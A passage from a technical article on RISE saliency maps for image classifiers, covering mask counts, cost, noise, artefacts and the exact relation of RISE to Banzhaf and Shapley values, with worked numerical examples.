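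A finer grid needs more masks. According to Sakowicz, 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid, while a fine one may need thousands or tens of thousands. He found that grids coarser than six by six converge quickly but give blurry maps, and that grids finer than 12 by 12 give noisy maps unless the user draws more than 10,000 masks. He recommends a keep probability of 20% to 50%. Above that range the maps locate important regions poorly, and well below it they converge slowly.

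### What a map costs

Each mask requires one forward pass, which is one run of the model on one image. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 passes to make a RISE map for ResNet-50, compared with 1,000 for LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the scores of masked images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes 8,000 passes as an obstacle to real-time explanations. Research that needs many maps takes even more passes. Sakowicz needed 2.4 billion for ResNet-50 alone to compare RISE with one variant on 50,000 images, three times each.

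The passes don't depend on each other's results, so a user can spread them over all available processors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the method "embarrassingly parallel" for this reason. By default, Xplique sends masked images through the model in batches of 32, so each map takes 125 batches.

The masks also do not depend on the class. Each pass returns the scores of all classes, so the same passes can produce a map for every class. This helped Petsiuk and colleagues explain why ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The maps for "sheep" and "cow" showed that the model recognised only the white sheep and mistook the black one for a cow.

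Sakowicz reports that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic can nearly halve the computing time. On 500 images, the switch changed the maps' quality scores by about 0.4% on average, but by about 25% in the worst case. He therefore recommends 32-bit arithmetic for studying just a few images.

The amount of computation RISE needs is especially apparent in digital pathology, because a scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) estimate that RISE needs thousands of passes per slide. They suggest batching, parallel processing or stratified sampling, which draws a set share of the masks from each of several groups. They also ask researchers to report the number, size and stride of their masks.

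### How many masks are enough

The random error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many. How much error a user can tolerate depends on how close together the values are. In the dog picture, the body and the grass differ by only 0.05. With 100 random masks, RISE would put them in the wrong order about once in four runs, and with 1,000 masks about once in 40. (With three regions one would simply try all eight coalitions, but the same arithmetic applies to larger grids.)

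Nobody knows the exact map for a real photograph, so the usual check is to make two maps from independent sets of masks and compare them. Features that appear in only one map are probably noise. The extra passes are still useful, because averaging the two maps gives a map made with twice as many masks.

Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues ran this check in *GeoXplain* (2026) on Aurora, a neural network that forecasts the weather. Their masks hid parts of one input variable, such as temperature, on a global grid of 18 by 36 cells. The average correlation between maps of the same forecast from independent draws of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. Even with 1,024 masks, the maps still differed noticeably.

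These numbers fit a simple rule. If each map is the exact map plus noise, and the noise is equally strong and unrelated in the two maps, their correlation is about

r = N / (N + k)

where k depends on the image, the model and the grid. A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives a k of about 480. The rule then predicts 0.06 for 32 masks, which is what Koprolin and colleagues measured. It also predicts that a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,000 masks. A user can estimate k from two short runs in the same way, before deciding on the length of the full run. The figures do not carry over directly to photographs, because Aurora's grid had 13 times as many cells as the original RISE grid, and Koprolin and colleagues used a blurred fill and centred the scores.

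They also report a "self-correlation" that rose from 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. This kind of measure compares a partial map with the final map, so it reaches 1.00 once both contain the same masks, however noisy the final map is. Measuring the remaining noise requires comparing maps made from independent draws of masks.

The measure of similarity also matters. Sakowicz used the *structural similarity index*, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and is 1 for identical pictures. He averaged it over several grids and keep probabilities. The following results are for RISE on 142 photographs, each showing a single object. The last column gives the share of maps whose highest point lay inside a box people had drawn around the object.

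| Masks | Similarity between runs | Highest point on the object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.957 | 76% |
| 250 | 0.982 | 83% |
| 500 | 0.991 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 85% |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 87% |

Even at a similarity of 0.957, the highest point of the map was often still in the wrong place. Anyone reporting the most important region should therefore check whether it stays the same between runs, regardless of the overall similarity.

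As they did for the goldfish, Brunke and colleagues compared three runs for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by measuring the distances between the maps. Each run used about four times as many masks as Petsiuk and colleagues drew for ResNet-50, yet with p = 0.5 the maps converged for only 389 photographs. A fixed number of masks therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, and the check needs to be repeated for each image that matters.

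Different runs can agree on a map that is uninformative. Sakowicz gives the extreme case of p = 1, where every mask shows the whole image. The first mask already produces the final map, and all runs agree perfectly, but the map is flat. He also found that blurring the masks more made runs agree better but lowered the maps' quality scores.

### Noise and other artefacts

*Background noise* appears as blotches, roughly the size of a grid cell, in parts of the image unrelated to the class. Petsiuk and colleagues show examples in which the map highlights the object but the background remains speckled. They attribute this partly to the limited number of masks and say it happens especially when objects differ in size.

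Some of this noise arises even if the masks have no effect on the model's score. If every masked image scores 0.9, the exact map is flat, but the estimate for each cell is 0.9 times the number of masks that showed it, divided by the expected number. With 4,000 binary masks and p = 0.5, a cell is visible about 2,000 times, give or take 32, so the values vary by about 1.6%. A colour scale that runs from the lowest to the highest value turns these differences into bright and dark patches. Dividing by the actual number of times a cell was visible removes this part of the noise, as does centring the scores.

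*Feature slicing*, as Sakowicz calls it, happens when a cell boundary runs through an important object. A mask shows all of an object with probability p if the object lies in one cell, but with probability p² if it lies across two, because both cells must be visible. For p = 0.125, the chance drops from one mask in eight to one in 64. Half of the object may not be enough to raise the model's score much, so the object looks less important than it is.

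Sakowicz demonstrated this with a photograph of several goldfish. He first drew the cells by hand so that each fish had its own, and a fish in the middle came out as the most important. When he split that fish between two cells, another fish became the most important. When he split the second fish too, part of the first fish ranked highest again. On a common colour scale, the last map seemed to contain no important object. The random shifts in RISE reduce this effect by cutting objects in different places, but an object larger than a cell is always cut somewhere.

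*Saliency misattribution* is credit that an irrelevant region receives because it was visible together with a relevant one. It appears in a map as a raised background, often in plain areas such as sky or lawn. Sakowicz showed it with an image cut into three cells, one with a dog, one with a cat and one with nothing of interest. As he raised the keep probability, the empty cell's saliency in the map for "dog" got closer to the dog cell's.

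He is only partly right to expect misattribution to fade as the number of masks grows. More masks remove the random differences between empty cells, but not the credit that those cells all share. Suppose the score is 1 whenever the dog is visible and 0 otherwise. The dog's cell then has a mean when included of 1. The mean for an empty cell is p, because a fraction p of the masks that show the empty cell also show the dog. The contrast is strong at p = 0.125, but at p = 0.9 the values are 1 and 0.9, even with unlimited masks.

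In this test, showing the cat raised the probability of "cat" and so lowered that of "dog", which left the cat's cell dark. The same competition between classes can leave a dark area in the middle of an object. In Sakowicz's maps of a bull mastiff, made with a high keep probability, the eyes and snout were the least important part of the image. These features are also typical of the pug and the Shih Tzu, so when most of the dog was already visible, showing them raised the probabilities of those breeds more than that of the bull mastiff. Drawing more masks doesn't remove the dark area, because it comes from the model's probabilities rather than from sampling.

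### VRISE and the shape of the mask

Sakowicz developed VRISE (Voronoi-RISE), a variant meant to get sharper maps from large cells. It scatters points at random over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into irregular polygons called a *Voronoi mesh*. Each mask shows a random selection of the polygons. VRISE uses many different meshes for one map, up to 1,000 in the main tests, instead of random shifts. It also replaces interpolation with an adjustable Gaussian blur and divides each score by the average brightness of its mask instead of by p.

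He compared the two methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with 49 cells, p = 0.5 and matching blur. The insertion score, the counterpart of the deletion score, measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as one adds pixels in order of importance.

| Model | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
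| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.099 | 0.658 | 87.3% |
| ResNet-50 | VRISE | 0.092 | 0.666 | 86.0% |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.088 | 0.597 | 86.0% |
| VGG16 | VRISE | 0.081 | 0.604 | 84.5% |

VRISE did slightly better than RISE on deletion and insertion, and slightly worse at placing the saliency map's highest point on the object. Sakowicz's insertion scores for RISE were well below those in the original paper, and he could not find the cause. His comparison of the two methods is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of VRISE with numbers published elsewhere.

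The polygons helped most when the cells were large. In a test on 200 images with 16 cells and p = 0.5, VRISE placed the highest point on the object in 76% of the maps, compared with 71% for RISE. With 81 cells, RISE did better, at 86% compared with 83.5% for VRISE. Photographs with several objects also tended to benefit more from the polygons than those with one.

The blur mattered more than the polygons. RISE ties blur strength to cell size, because both depend on how much the grid is enlarged. VRISE sets them separately, and a weaker blur than RISE's often gave better maps. Sakowicz explored this on only two images, and he suggests testing RISE itself with an adjustable blur, which might give much of the improvement without the polygons. VRISE also needs about 100 meshes to make up for the missing shifts and takes longer to produce its masks, so it offers no speed advantage.

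### Getting by with fewer masks

Petsiuk and colleagues left the smarter choice of masks to future work. One simple saving is to avoid masks that show everything or nothing, since they cannot distinguish between regions. For a grid of n cells, the chance of drawing one is

p^n + (1 − p)^n

With nine cells and p = 0.1, this chance is about 39%. Sakowicz's mask generator replaces these useless grids with new ones. For 16 cells and p = 0.125, where nearly 12% of the masks would otherwise be useless, his maps approached their final form about 2.5% faster on average. For the original settings, with 49 cells and p = 0.5, the chance is practically zero, so there is nothing to gain.

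He also built a generator that shows the same number of cells in every mask. This removes one source of variation between masks, but the average then covers only coalitions of one size, so it no longer estimates exactly the same quantity.

Another variant uses only the most informative masks. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) adapts RISE to models that turn an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It scores each mask by the distance between two embeddings, keeps the masks with the highest and lowest distances, then adds up one group and subtracts the other. Using both groups averages out more noise than using one, and the maps hardly changed whether 10% or 50% of the masks were kept. The model must still score every mask before the selection, so selecting masks does not by itself save any forward passes.

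Other researchers draw more information from each pass by replacing the weighted average with a different statistic. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a 2022 method that measures the statistical dependence between the masks and the scores, and reports that it is more efficient than plain averaging. *Sparks of Explainability* proposes a method based on *Sobol indices*, which measure how much of the variation in the score comes from showing and hiding a region. A Sobol index is never negative, so the resulting map shows how strongly each region affects the score but not whether it raises or lowers it. In a RISE map, the grass that lowers the "dog" score gets a lower value than the head that raises it.

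## What a RISE map measures: its link to Banzhaf and Shapley values

With a keep probability of 0.5, an exact RISE map of the dog picture gives the head 0.675, the body 0.575 and the grass 0.525. The Banzhaf values of these regions are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. Each RISE value is half the region's Banzhaf value plus 0.45, the average score over all eight coalitions. This average equals the head's Banzhaf value only by coincidence. The same kind of conversion works for every model and every keep probability, as long as the masks are binary and show or hide each region independently.

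Covert and colleagues called RISE's rule "mean when included" and noted that it is close to the Banzhaf value. With p = 0.5, a region's Banzhaf value is the mean score of the coalitions that contain it minus the mean score of those that don't. RISE computes only the first mean.

### Deriving the identity

Take a region i and a keep probability p. Let A be the mean score over masks that show i, and B the mean score over masks that hide it. Because the masks show or hide each region independently, the other regions are visible equally often in both groups. The two means therefore differ only by what i itself adds, averaged over random sets T of other regions:

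A − B = E[ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ] = W

W is the weighted Banzhaf value of i. Region i is visible in a share p of all masks, so the overall mean score is

E[v] = pA + (1 − p)B

Replacing B with A − W gives E[v] = A − (1 − p)W, or

**mean when included = E[v] + (1 − p) × weighted Banzhaf value**

The factor 1 − p appears because the overall mean already includes masks that show region i. Making i always visible changes only the masks that hide it, which are a fraction 1 − p of the total.

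For the dog picture at p = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Region | Mean when visible | Mean when hidden | Difference (Banzhaf value) | 0.45 + 0.5 × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Body | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| Grass | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.525 |

Lin and colleagues list the weight that each rule gives to a coalition's score when p = 0.5. RISE gives 1/2^(n−1) to every coalition that contains i and zero to the rest. The Banzhaf value gives +1/2^(n−1) to coalitions with i and −1/2^(n−1) to coalitions without it. In E[v], every coalition has a weight of 1/2^n. Subtracting this from the RISE weights leaves +1/2^n for coalitions with i and −1/2^n for the others, which is half the Banzhaf weights.

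*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) derives a matching result for linear models in a different way. It shows that RISE gives each input the product of its value and its gradient, up to one multiplicative and one additive constant. For binary masks, the identity gives both constants. If region i always adds the same amount, its weighted Banzhaf value is that amount for every p, so the multiplicative constant is 1 − p and the additive constant is E[v].

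### Reading the numbers in a map

Since every region gets the same E[v] and the same factor 1 − p, RISE and the weighted Banzhaf value rank the regions identically. If each map's colour scale runs from its lowest value to its highest, the two pictures are also identical. The numbers themselves need more careful interpretation, because E[v] and the factor 1 − p make RISE scores differ from weighted Banzhaf values.

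Suppose the dog picture has a fourth region, a patch of sky that never changes the score. Its Banzhaf value is zero, but its RISE value is 0.45, two thirds of the head's. In an exact RISE map, a null player like this one always has the value E[v], so a high value may mean only that the model gives most masked images a high score.

The values also do not add up to the full image's score. In the dog picture, they sum to 1.775 without the sky, although the full image scores 0.80. For n regions, the sum includes E[v] n times, so cutting the image into more regions can make the sum almost arbitrarily large. On a seven-by-seven grid with a mean score of 0.4, the E[v] terms alone add up to 19.6.

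The offset can also hide the sign of an attribution. At p = 0.9, most masks show nearly the whole dog, and the grass has a weighted Banzhaf value of −0.042 but a RISE value of 0.741. Only comparing the RISE value with the mean score, 0.745, shows that the grass lowers the score on average. The head's weighted Banzhaf value is 0.418 at this setting, but its RISE value is only 0.042 above the mean because the weighted Banzhaf value is multiplied by 1 − p = 0.1.

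For the same reason, raw values from two maps are hard to compare. An irrelevant patch of lawn in an easily recognised photograph can have a higher RISE value than the head of a dog in a difficult one. Maps of two classes for one photograph have the same problem, because each class has its own mean score. To compare maps, users need to subtract each map's mean score and, if the keep probabilities differ, divide the result by 1 − p.

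Under the limits that Lin and colleagues derive for small changes in the scores, RISE has no advantage over Banzhaf values at p = 0.5, relative to the differences between regions. If every coalition's score changes by at most ε, a region's mean score when included also changes by at most ε, while its Banzhaf value can change by 2ε because it is the difference between two means. But the differences between regions in a RISE map are also only half as large as those between their Banzhaf values.

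### Comparisons on real data

Covert and colleagues tested the predicted correlation on breast cancer data rather than images. They trained a logistic regression to predict tumour subtypes from the activity of 100 genes in 510 patients. Each explanation measured how much the genes contributed to the model's accuracy over the whole data set. The means when included correlated with the Banzhaf values, as predicted.

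If both sets of values are exact and use the same value function and keep probability, the identity predicts a correlation of 1, unless all the values are equal. A correlation below 1 comes from errors in the estimates, so a test of this kind mainly checks whether they are based on enough coalitions.

In another experiment, Covert and colleagues explained a model that predicted people's income from 12 features. For 256 people, they measured the Euclidean distance between explanations, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The mean when included was much further from the other rules than they were from one another. They explain that the mean when included is not an average of marginal contributions. The identity accounts for the result more precisely, since Euclidean distance counts a shared offset and a shared scale, which correlation ignores.

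Their experiment on handwritten digits shows how far estimates can depart from the theory. They removed pixels in order of attributed importance and measured the model's loss, so a higher deletion score was better. With black as the fill in both the explanations and the test, the mean when included scored 9.5 and the Banzhaf value 5.6. Exact values at the same keep probability would rank the pixels identically and give the same score, so the gap must come from how the values were estimated or from a difference in the masks. Sampling error is a likely cause because each of a digit's 784 pixels was a separate player.

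### Subtracting the mean score

Subtracting the mean score from a finished RISE map gives a null player a value of zero on average. Dividing the result by 1 − p then yields estimates of the weighted Banzhaf values. This needs no extra forward passes, because the mean of the recorded scores estimates E[v].

This correction does not make the map less noisy, since it shifts every region by the same amount. Subtracting the mean from each score before multiplying it by the mask, which is called *centring*, does reduce the noise:

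centred value of i = [ 1 / (pN) ] × Σ (score of mask k − mean score) × M_k(i), for k = 1 to N

Without centring, each extra appearance that a region makes by chance adds a whole score to its total, even if the region is a null player (one that has no effect). Centring makes this addition zero on average for a null player.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a null player, whose visibility M is independent of the score v. Without centring, each mask contributes vM/p. The mean of this quantity is E[v]. Its mean square is E[v²]/p, because M² = M and M equals 1 with probability p. Averaging over N masks therefore gives a variance of

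(E[v²]/p − E[v]²) / N

If the user subtracts the exact mean from every score, the contribution becomes (v − E[v])M/p, which has a mean of zero. The variance of the average falls to

Var(v) / (pN)

The amount removed is E[v]² (1 − p) / (pN), which is the noise that would be present even if every masked image received the same score.

In practice, the exact mean is unknown, so the user subtracts the average of the N recorded scores. This works even better than subtracting the exact mean, because it also removes the increase in all regions' values when a run happens to contain many high-scoring masks. For large N, the variance is then about Var(v)(1 − p) / (pN). The centred values are too small by a factor of 1 − 1/N on average, but this bias is negligible for thousands of masks.

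The standard errors below are for a null player, with a mean score of 0.4, a variance of 0.04, p = 0.5 and 4,000 masks.

| Estimate | Standard error | Uncentred masks needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| No centring | 0.0077 | 4,000 |
| Exact mean subtracted from each score | 0.0045 | 12,000 |
| Average of the recorded scores subtracted | 0.0032 | 24,000 |

For a region that does affect the score, subtracting the exact mean reduces the variance by

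E[v] × (2A − E[v]) × (1 − p) / (pN)

where A is the region's mean when included. With non-negative scores, centring therefore helps unless A is less than half the overall mean. Only a region that suppresses the class strongly falls below that level.

Estimators that also use the masks without region i can suffer from the same noise. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) analyses a general estimator that multiplies each sampled score by a positive or negative weight. For a Banzhaf value with p = 0.5, the weight is +2 if the mask shows i and −2 if it hides it. Adding a constant to every score leaves the expected result unchanged, but not its variance. In the example above, a null player's standard error is 0.014 without centring and 0.006 with it. (These figures are on the Banzhaf scale, which is twice the scale of a centred RISE map at p = 0.5.)

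*Data Banzhaf* (2022) applies Banzhaf values to training examples instead of image regions. It takes the mean score of sampled coalitions that contain a player and subtracts the mean score of those that do not, so a constant added to every score cancels exactly. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) warns that this estimator can still have high variance, because a coalition's score is usually much larger than a single player's marginal contribution. Using separate means removes the noise from the average level of the scores, but not the noise from other regions appearing and disappearing. Regression estimators can reduce the remaining noise by accounting for all the regions together.

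### Averaging over p gives the Shapley value

In 1972, the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to extend a game from all-or-nothing participation to probabilities. Let each region j have its own keep probability x_j. The *multilinear extension* of the game is the expected score as a function of all these probabilities:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ [ product of x_j for j in S ] × [ product of (1 − x_j) for j not in S ] × v(S)

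where the sum runs over all coalitions S. No variable appears with a power higher than one, so F is a straight line if only one region's probability changes. If all the probabilities equal p, then F equals E[v], and its slope in the direction of region i is the weighted Banzhaf value of i. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes out this slope as a sum over coalitions, with the weights p^s (1 − p)^(n−1−s).

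This gives the RISE identity a geometric meaning. If every region starts with keep probability p and we raise region i's probability to 1, the expected score rises with slope W over a distance of 1 − p. It therefore increases by (1 − p)W, to the mean score when region i is included. For the head at p = 0.5, the expected score rises from 0.45 to 0.675.

Owen also showed that averaging the slope over all values of p gives the Shapley value:

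Shapley value of i = ∫ W_i(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

As *DU-Shapley* (2023) explains in words, a player's Shapley value is its expected marginal contribution to a random set, when one first draws the inclusion probability uniformly between 0 and 1. According to *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025), the proof rests on a standard integral:

∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−1−s) dp = s! (n − 1 − s)! / n!

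The left side is the average weight of a coalition in the weighted Banzhaf value, and the right side is the coalition's weight in the Shapley value. With three regions, the integral gives 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other region, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other regions, which matches Shapley's formula.

In the dog picture, the weighted Banzhaf values are short polynomials in p.

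| Region | W(p) | Value at p = 0.5 | Average over p (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.4 + 0.2p − 0.2p² | 0.45 | 0.433 |
| Body | 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p² | 0.25 | 0.233 |
| Grass | 0.3 − 0.2p − 0.2p² | 0.15 | 0.133 |

Owen's formula also shows why Shapley values sum to v(all regions) − v(no regions), while weighted Banzhaf values generally do not. The weighted Banzhaf values of all regions sum to the rate at which E[v] changes as the common keep probability p rises. By Owen's formula, the average of this rate over p from 0 to 1 is the sum of the Shapley values. That average also equals the total change in E[v], which is v(all regions) − v(no regions). The rate at a single p generally differs from the average.

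A further example uses a type of game from the *Anchor-and-Propagate* paper, in which the score is the chance that at least one visible region is sufficient. Suppose a photograph shows three dogs and some lawn, and each visible dog independently convinces the model with probability 0.9. For each dog,

W(p) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.9p)²

At p = 0.5 this is 0.272, and its average over p is 0.333, a third of the full image's score of 0.999. The RISE map at p = 0.5 gives each dog 0.970 and every part of the lawn 0.834. The lawn's value is just the mean score, which is high because most masks leave at least one dog visible.

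### Averaging uncorrected RISE maps does not

It may seem that one could get Shapley values by making RISE maps at many keep probabilities and averaging them. But the average of the uncorrected maps is

∫ E[v] dp + ∫ (1 − p) W_i(p) dp

The first term is the same for every region, so it only shifts the map. The second term changes the explanation. The factor 1 − p gives more weight to low keep probabilities, where few other regions are visible. After integration, all the coalitions of size s that region i can join have a combined weight of

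(n − s) / [ n(n + 1) ]

whereas the Shapley value gives every size the same weight, 1/n. With 49 regions, adding a region to an empty image counts 49 times as much as adding it to an otherwise complete one.

For three regions, the combined weights are 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12. They sum to 1/2, so doubling the second term puts it on the same scale as the Shapley value. The head and the body then get 0.433 and 0.233, as before, because each adds the same amount on average to an empty image as to an otherwise complete one. The grass, which helps most in an empty image, gets 0.200 instead of its Shapley value of 0.133.

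A slightly different game would also change the ranking. If the grass alone scored 0.40 instead of 0.30, the body would have a Shapley value of 0.217 and the grass 0.167. But the average of uncorrected RISE maps would put the grass ahead of the body, at 0.250 compared with 0.217 on the doubled scale.

To avoid this, the user can centre each map and divide it by its own 1 − p before averaging. In the dog picture, two exact maps corrected this way, at p = 0.211 and p = 0.789, are enough to recover the Shapley values, because W(p) is quadratic and two well-chosen points give its exact average. With 49 regions, W(p) can have degree up to 48, so a few values of p will generally give only an approximation. Values of p very close to 0 or 1 are also awkward, because nearly all masks then treat a given region the same way, hiding it near 0 and showing it near 1. At p = 1, no mask hides anything, so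 the map gives no information about W.

### Masks that are not independent

Another shortcut, drawing a new p for every mask and combining all the masks in a single RISE map, breaks the independence that the identity requires. A mask that shows the irrelevant patch of sky probably came from a high p, so it is likely to show more of the dog too. In the dog picture with the sky added, the mean score is 0.433 over all masks but 0.570 over masks that show the sky. Centring would therefore leave the sky with an attribution of 0.137.

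Showing a fixed number of regions in every mask causes the opposite error. Suppose every mask shows two of the four regions. If the sky is one of them, only one useful region can be visible, and the mean score is (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.30. The mean over all six possible masks is 0.467. The sky therefore gets −0.167 after centring, although adding it never lowers a coalition's score.

Both designs can produce correct values if the masks are weighted suitably. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains that values of this kind can be written as two sums, one over the coalitions that include a player and one over those that don't. A coalition's weight in these sums must account for the probability of drawing it. For weighted Banzhaf values, the plain mean of the scores over the masks that include a region does this correctly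 only if regions are included independently of each other.

### Soft masks and shared cells

Because RISE interpolates its masks, its link to the Banzhaf value is only approximate when the players are pixels or sharply cut regions. The link is exact again when the players are the entries of the small grid.

Suppose first that there is no random shift. Each pattern of visible grid entries then produces one particular soft mask, and v(S) is the model's score for the image under that mask. The mask value at a pixel λ is a weighted average of nearby grid entries, with interpolation weights a_c(λ) that sum to 1. Because the RISE formula is linear in the mask value, the map at λ is the same weighted average of the entries' means when included:

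map at λ = E[v] + (1 − p) × Σ a_c(λ) W_c

where W_c is the weighted Banzhaf value of grid entry c. In other words, interpolating the masks interpolates the attributions. If a pixel lies halfway between an entry for the head with a Banzhaf value of 0.45 and an entry for the sky with a value of zero, it gets 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.5625 at p = 0.5. The pixel may show nothing but sky and still score above the mean.

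RISE also shifts the grid at random by 0 to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. This gives 33 × 33 = 1,089 grid positions, each of which defines a slightly different game. The exact RISE map is the average of the interpolated maps from all these games, and its offset is the mean score over all of them.

The players in these games are grid entries, which have soft edges. Hiding one entry leaves a dim border where the neighbouring entries are visible, and models can often recognise an object in a dimmed image. The entry may therefore have a smaller value than a region that the mask hides completely. No choice of offset and scale can correct this, because the dimming changes the scores themselves.

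Neighbouring pixels also share grid entries, so the lawn next to a dog's ear receives some of the ear's credit, even when the masks are randomly shifted. The null-player property therefore guarantees a value of zero for an irrelevant grid entry but not for an irrelevant pixel, however many masks are drawn.

### Leaving out the division by the mean mask

The formula that Petsiuk and colleagues derive divides the weighted sum of the masks by p as well as by N. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* and *TriggerNet* (2025), which describes a system for detecting mites on palm plants, divide only by N. Their version gives

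p × E[v] + p(1 − p) × weighted Banzhaf value

For the dog picture at p = 0.5, this halves the three values to 0.3375, 0.2875 and 0.2625. These are no longer means when included, so the correct amount to subtract is p × E[v]. Subtracting E[v] would make all three negative.

*TriggerNet* normalises the map afterwards. If it rescales the map using the minimum and maximum values, this removes both the missing factor and the offset, so the omission doesn't affect the final picture. The omission does matter when a user compares or averages unnormalised maps made with different keep probabilities. For example, if a model gives every masked image a score of 0.9, its map would be 0.09 everywhere at p = 0.1 and 0.81 everywhere at p = 0.9.

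## Estimating Banzhaf and Shapley values of image regions

A centred RISE map estimates the weighted Banzhaf values, up to the factor 1 − p. Other procedures are more accurate with the same number of forward passes, and some estimate Shapley values instead. The pass counts below are for the 49 regions of a seven-by-seven grid, and comparisons assume 20 passes per region, or 980 in all.

### Revealing one region at a time

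The most direct method follows the definition. The user picks a region, draws a random coalition of the other regions, scores the image with and without the chosen region, and averages the differences over many draws. For Banzhaf values, each of the other regions is independently visible with probability 1/2. Each marginal contribution takes two passes through the model, so 980 passes give only ten contributions for each of 49 regions.

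For Shapley values, *permutation sampling* is cheaper:

1. Score the fully hidden image and the full image.
2. Put the 49 regions in a random order.
3. Reveal them one by one in that order, and credit each change in the score to the region just revealed.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each region's credits.

Each order takes 48 new passes because the scores of the fully masked and unmasked images are already known. Twenty orders therefore take 962 passes, including the two for those images, and give 20 marginal contributions per region. The estimates satisfy efficiency after any number of orders, and a null player's estimate is exactly zero.

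Regions whose contributions vary more between orders need more orders for an equally precise estimate. In the dog picture, the grass contributes between −0.10 and 0.30, depending on its place in the order. Its Shapley value is 0.133, and the estimate from 20 orders has a standard error of 0.038.

### Using every mask for every region

*Data Banzhaf* uses *maximum sample reuse* to value training examples. Applied to image regions, the method takes the mean score of the masks that show a region and subtracts the mean score of those that hide it. With 980 masks at p = 0.5, about 490 show each region and about 490 hide it, so every score is used in the estimates for all 49 regions.

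The drawback is noise from the other regions. If the scores have a variance of 0.04, a region with no effect gets an estimate with a standard error of 0.013, whereas the direct procedure would give it exactly zero. With n regions and m passes, the two variances are approximately

maximum sample reuse: 4 × Var(score) / m

direct procedure: 2n × Var(marginal contribution) / m

The direct procedure is therefore more accurate for a region if the variance of the region's marginal contributions is less than 2/n times the variance of the scores. In the example, the standard deviation of the marginal contributions would have to be below 0.04. If each region adds a fixed amount whatever the mask, its marginal contributions do not vary, and reusing masks only adds noise.

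The known guarantees instead favor maximum sample reuse, but they bound the error relative to the largest score in the game, which can be much larger than any region's value. According to *Kernel Banzhaf*, the direct procedure needs a number of passes proportional to n² log n to guarantee a given accuracy, while maximum sample reuse needs a number proportional to n log n.

### Fitting a linear model to the scores

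A linear model predicts a masked image's score as a constant plus one coefficient for each visible region. Least-squares fitting finds the constant and coefficients that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. The errors can be weighted more heavily for some coalitions. The fitted coefficients are the attributions, and the weights determine which value they equal, such as the Banzhaf or Shapley value.

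If all coalitions have equal weight, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values. This is because, over all coalitions, each region's visibility is uncorrelated with every other's, so each coefficient is the mean score with the region minus the mean score without it. By the same argument, if a coalition of size s has weight p^s (1 − p)^(n−s), where p is the keep probability, the coefficients are the weighted Banzhaf values.

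Shapley values require the *Shapley kernel*, which gives a coalition of size s the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose s) × s × (n − s) ]

where "n choose s" is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full image, so the model has to match both scores exactly. This forces the coefficients to add up to the difference between them.

For the dog picture, the two fits give the following predictions.

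| Visible regions | Score | Fit with equal weights | Fit with the Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.233 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| H, B | 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.667 |
| H, G | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.567 |
| B, G | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.367 |
| H, B, G | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.80 |

The coefficients are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15 in the first fit, and 0.433, 0.233 and 0.133 in the second. Neither model can reproduce the 0.90 for the head and body together, because a linear model has no term for an effect that two regions have only in combination.

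LIME also fits a linear model to masked images, and Lin and colleagues note in an appendix that its default weights for images come close to producing Banzhaf values. A short calculation shows how close. The LIME software shows each region with probability 0.5 and gives a mask with s visible regions the weight

exp( −d² / (2 × 0.25²) ), where d = 1 − √(s/n)

On a grid of 49 cells, three quarters of the masks show between 21 and 28 cells. Over that range, the weight LIME gives a mask rises from 0.39 to 0.62, or roughly 7% per additional visible cell. Multiplying the weight by a constant factor for each visible cell has the same effect as raising the keep probability, here from 0.50 to about 0.52. LIME's coefficients are therefore close to weighted Banzhaf values at p = 0.52, except that a penalty on large coefficients shrinks them slightly.

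### Kernel Banzhaf and Kernel SHAP

Fitting to all 2^49 coalitions is impossible, so the practical methods fit to a sample. *Kernel Banzhaf* does this for Banzhaf values:

1. Draw a mask by tossing a fair coin for each of the 49 cells.
2. Add the opposite mask, which shows exactly the cells that the first one hides.
3. Score both, and repeat until there are 490 pairs.
4. Code each visible cell as +1/2 and each hidden cell as −1/2, and fit 49 coefficients by least squares.

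The fit itself takes about 980 × 49², or 2.4 million, multiplications, far fewer than the roughly four billion in a single pass through ResNet-50.

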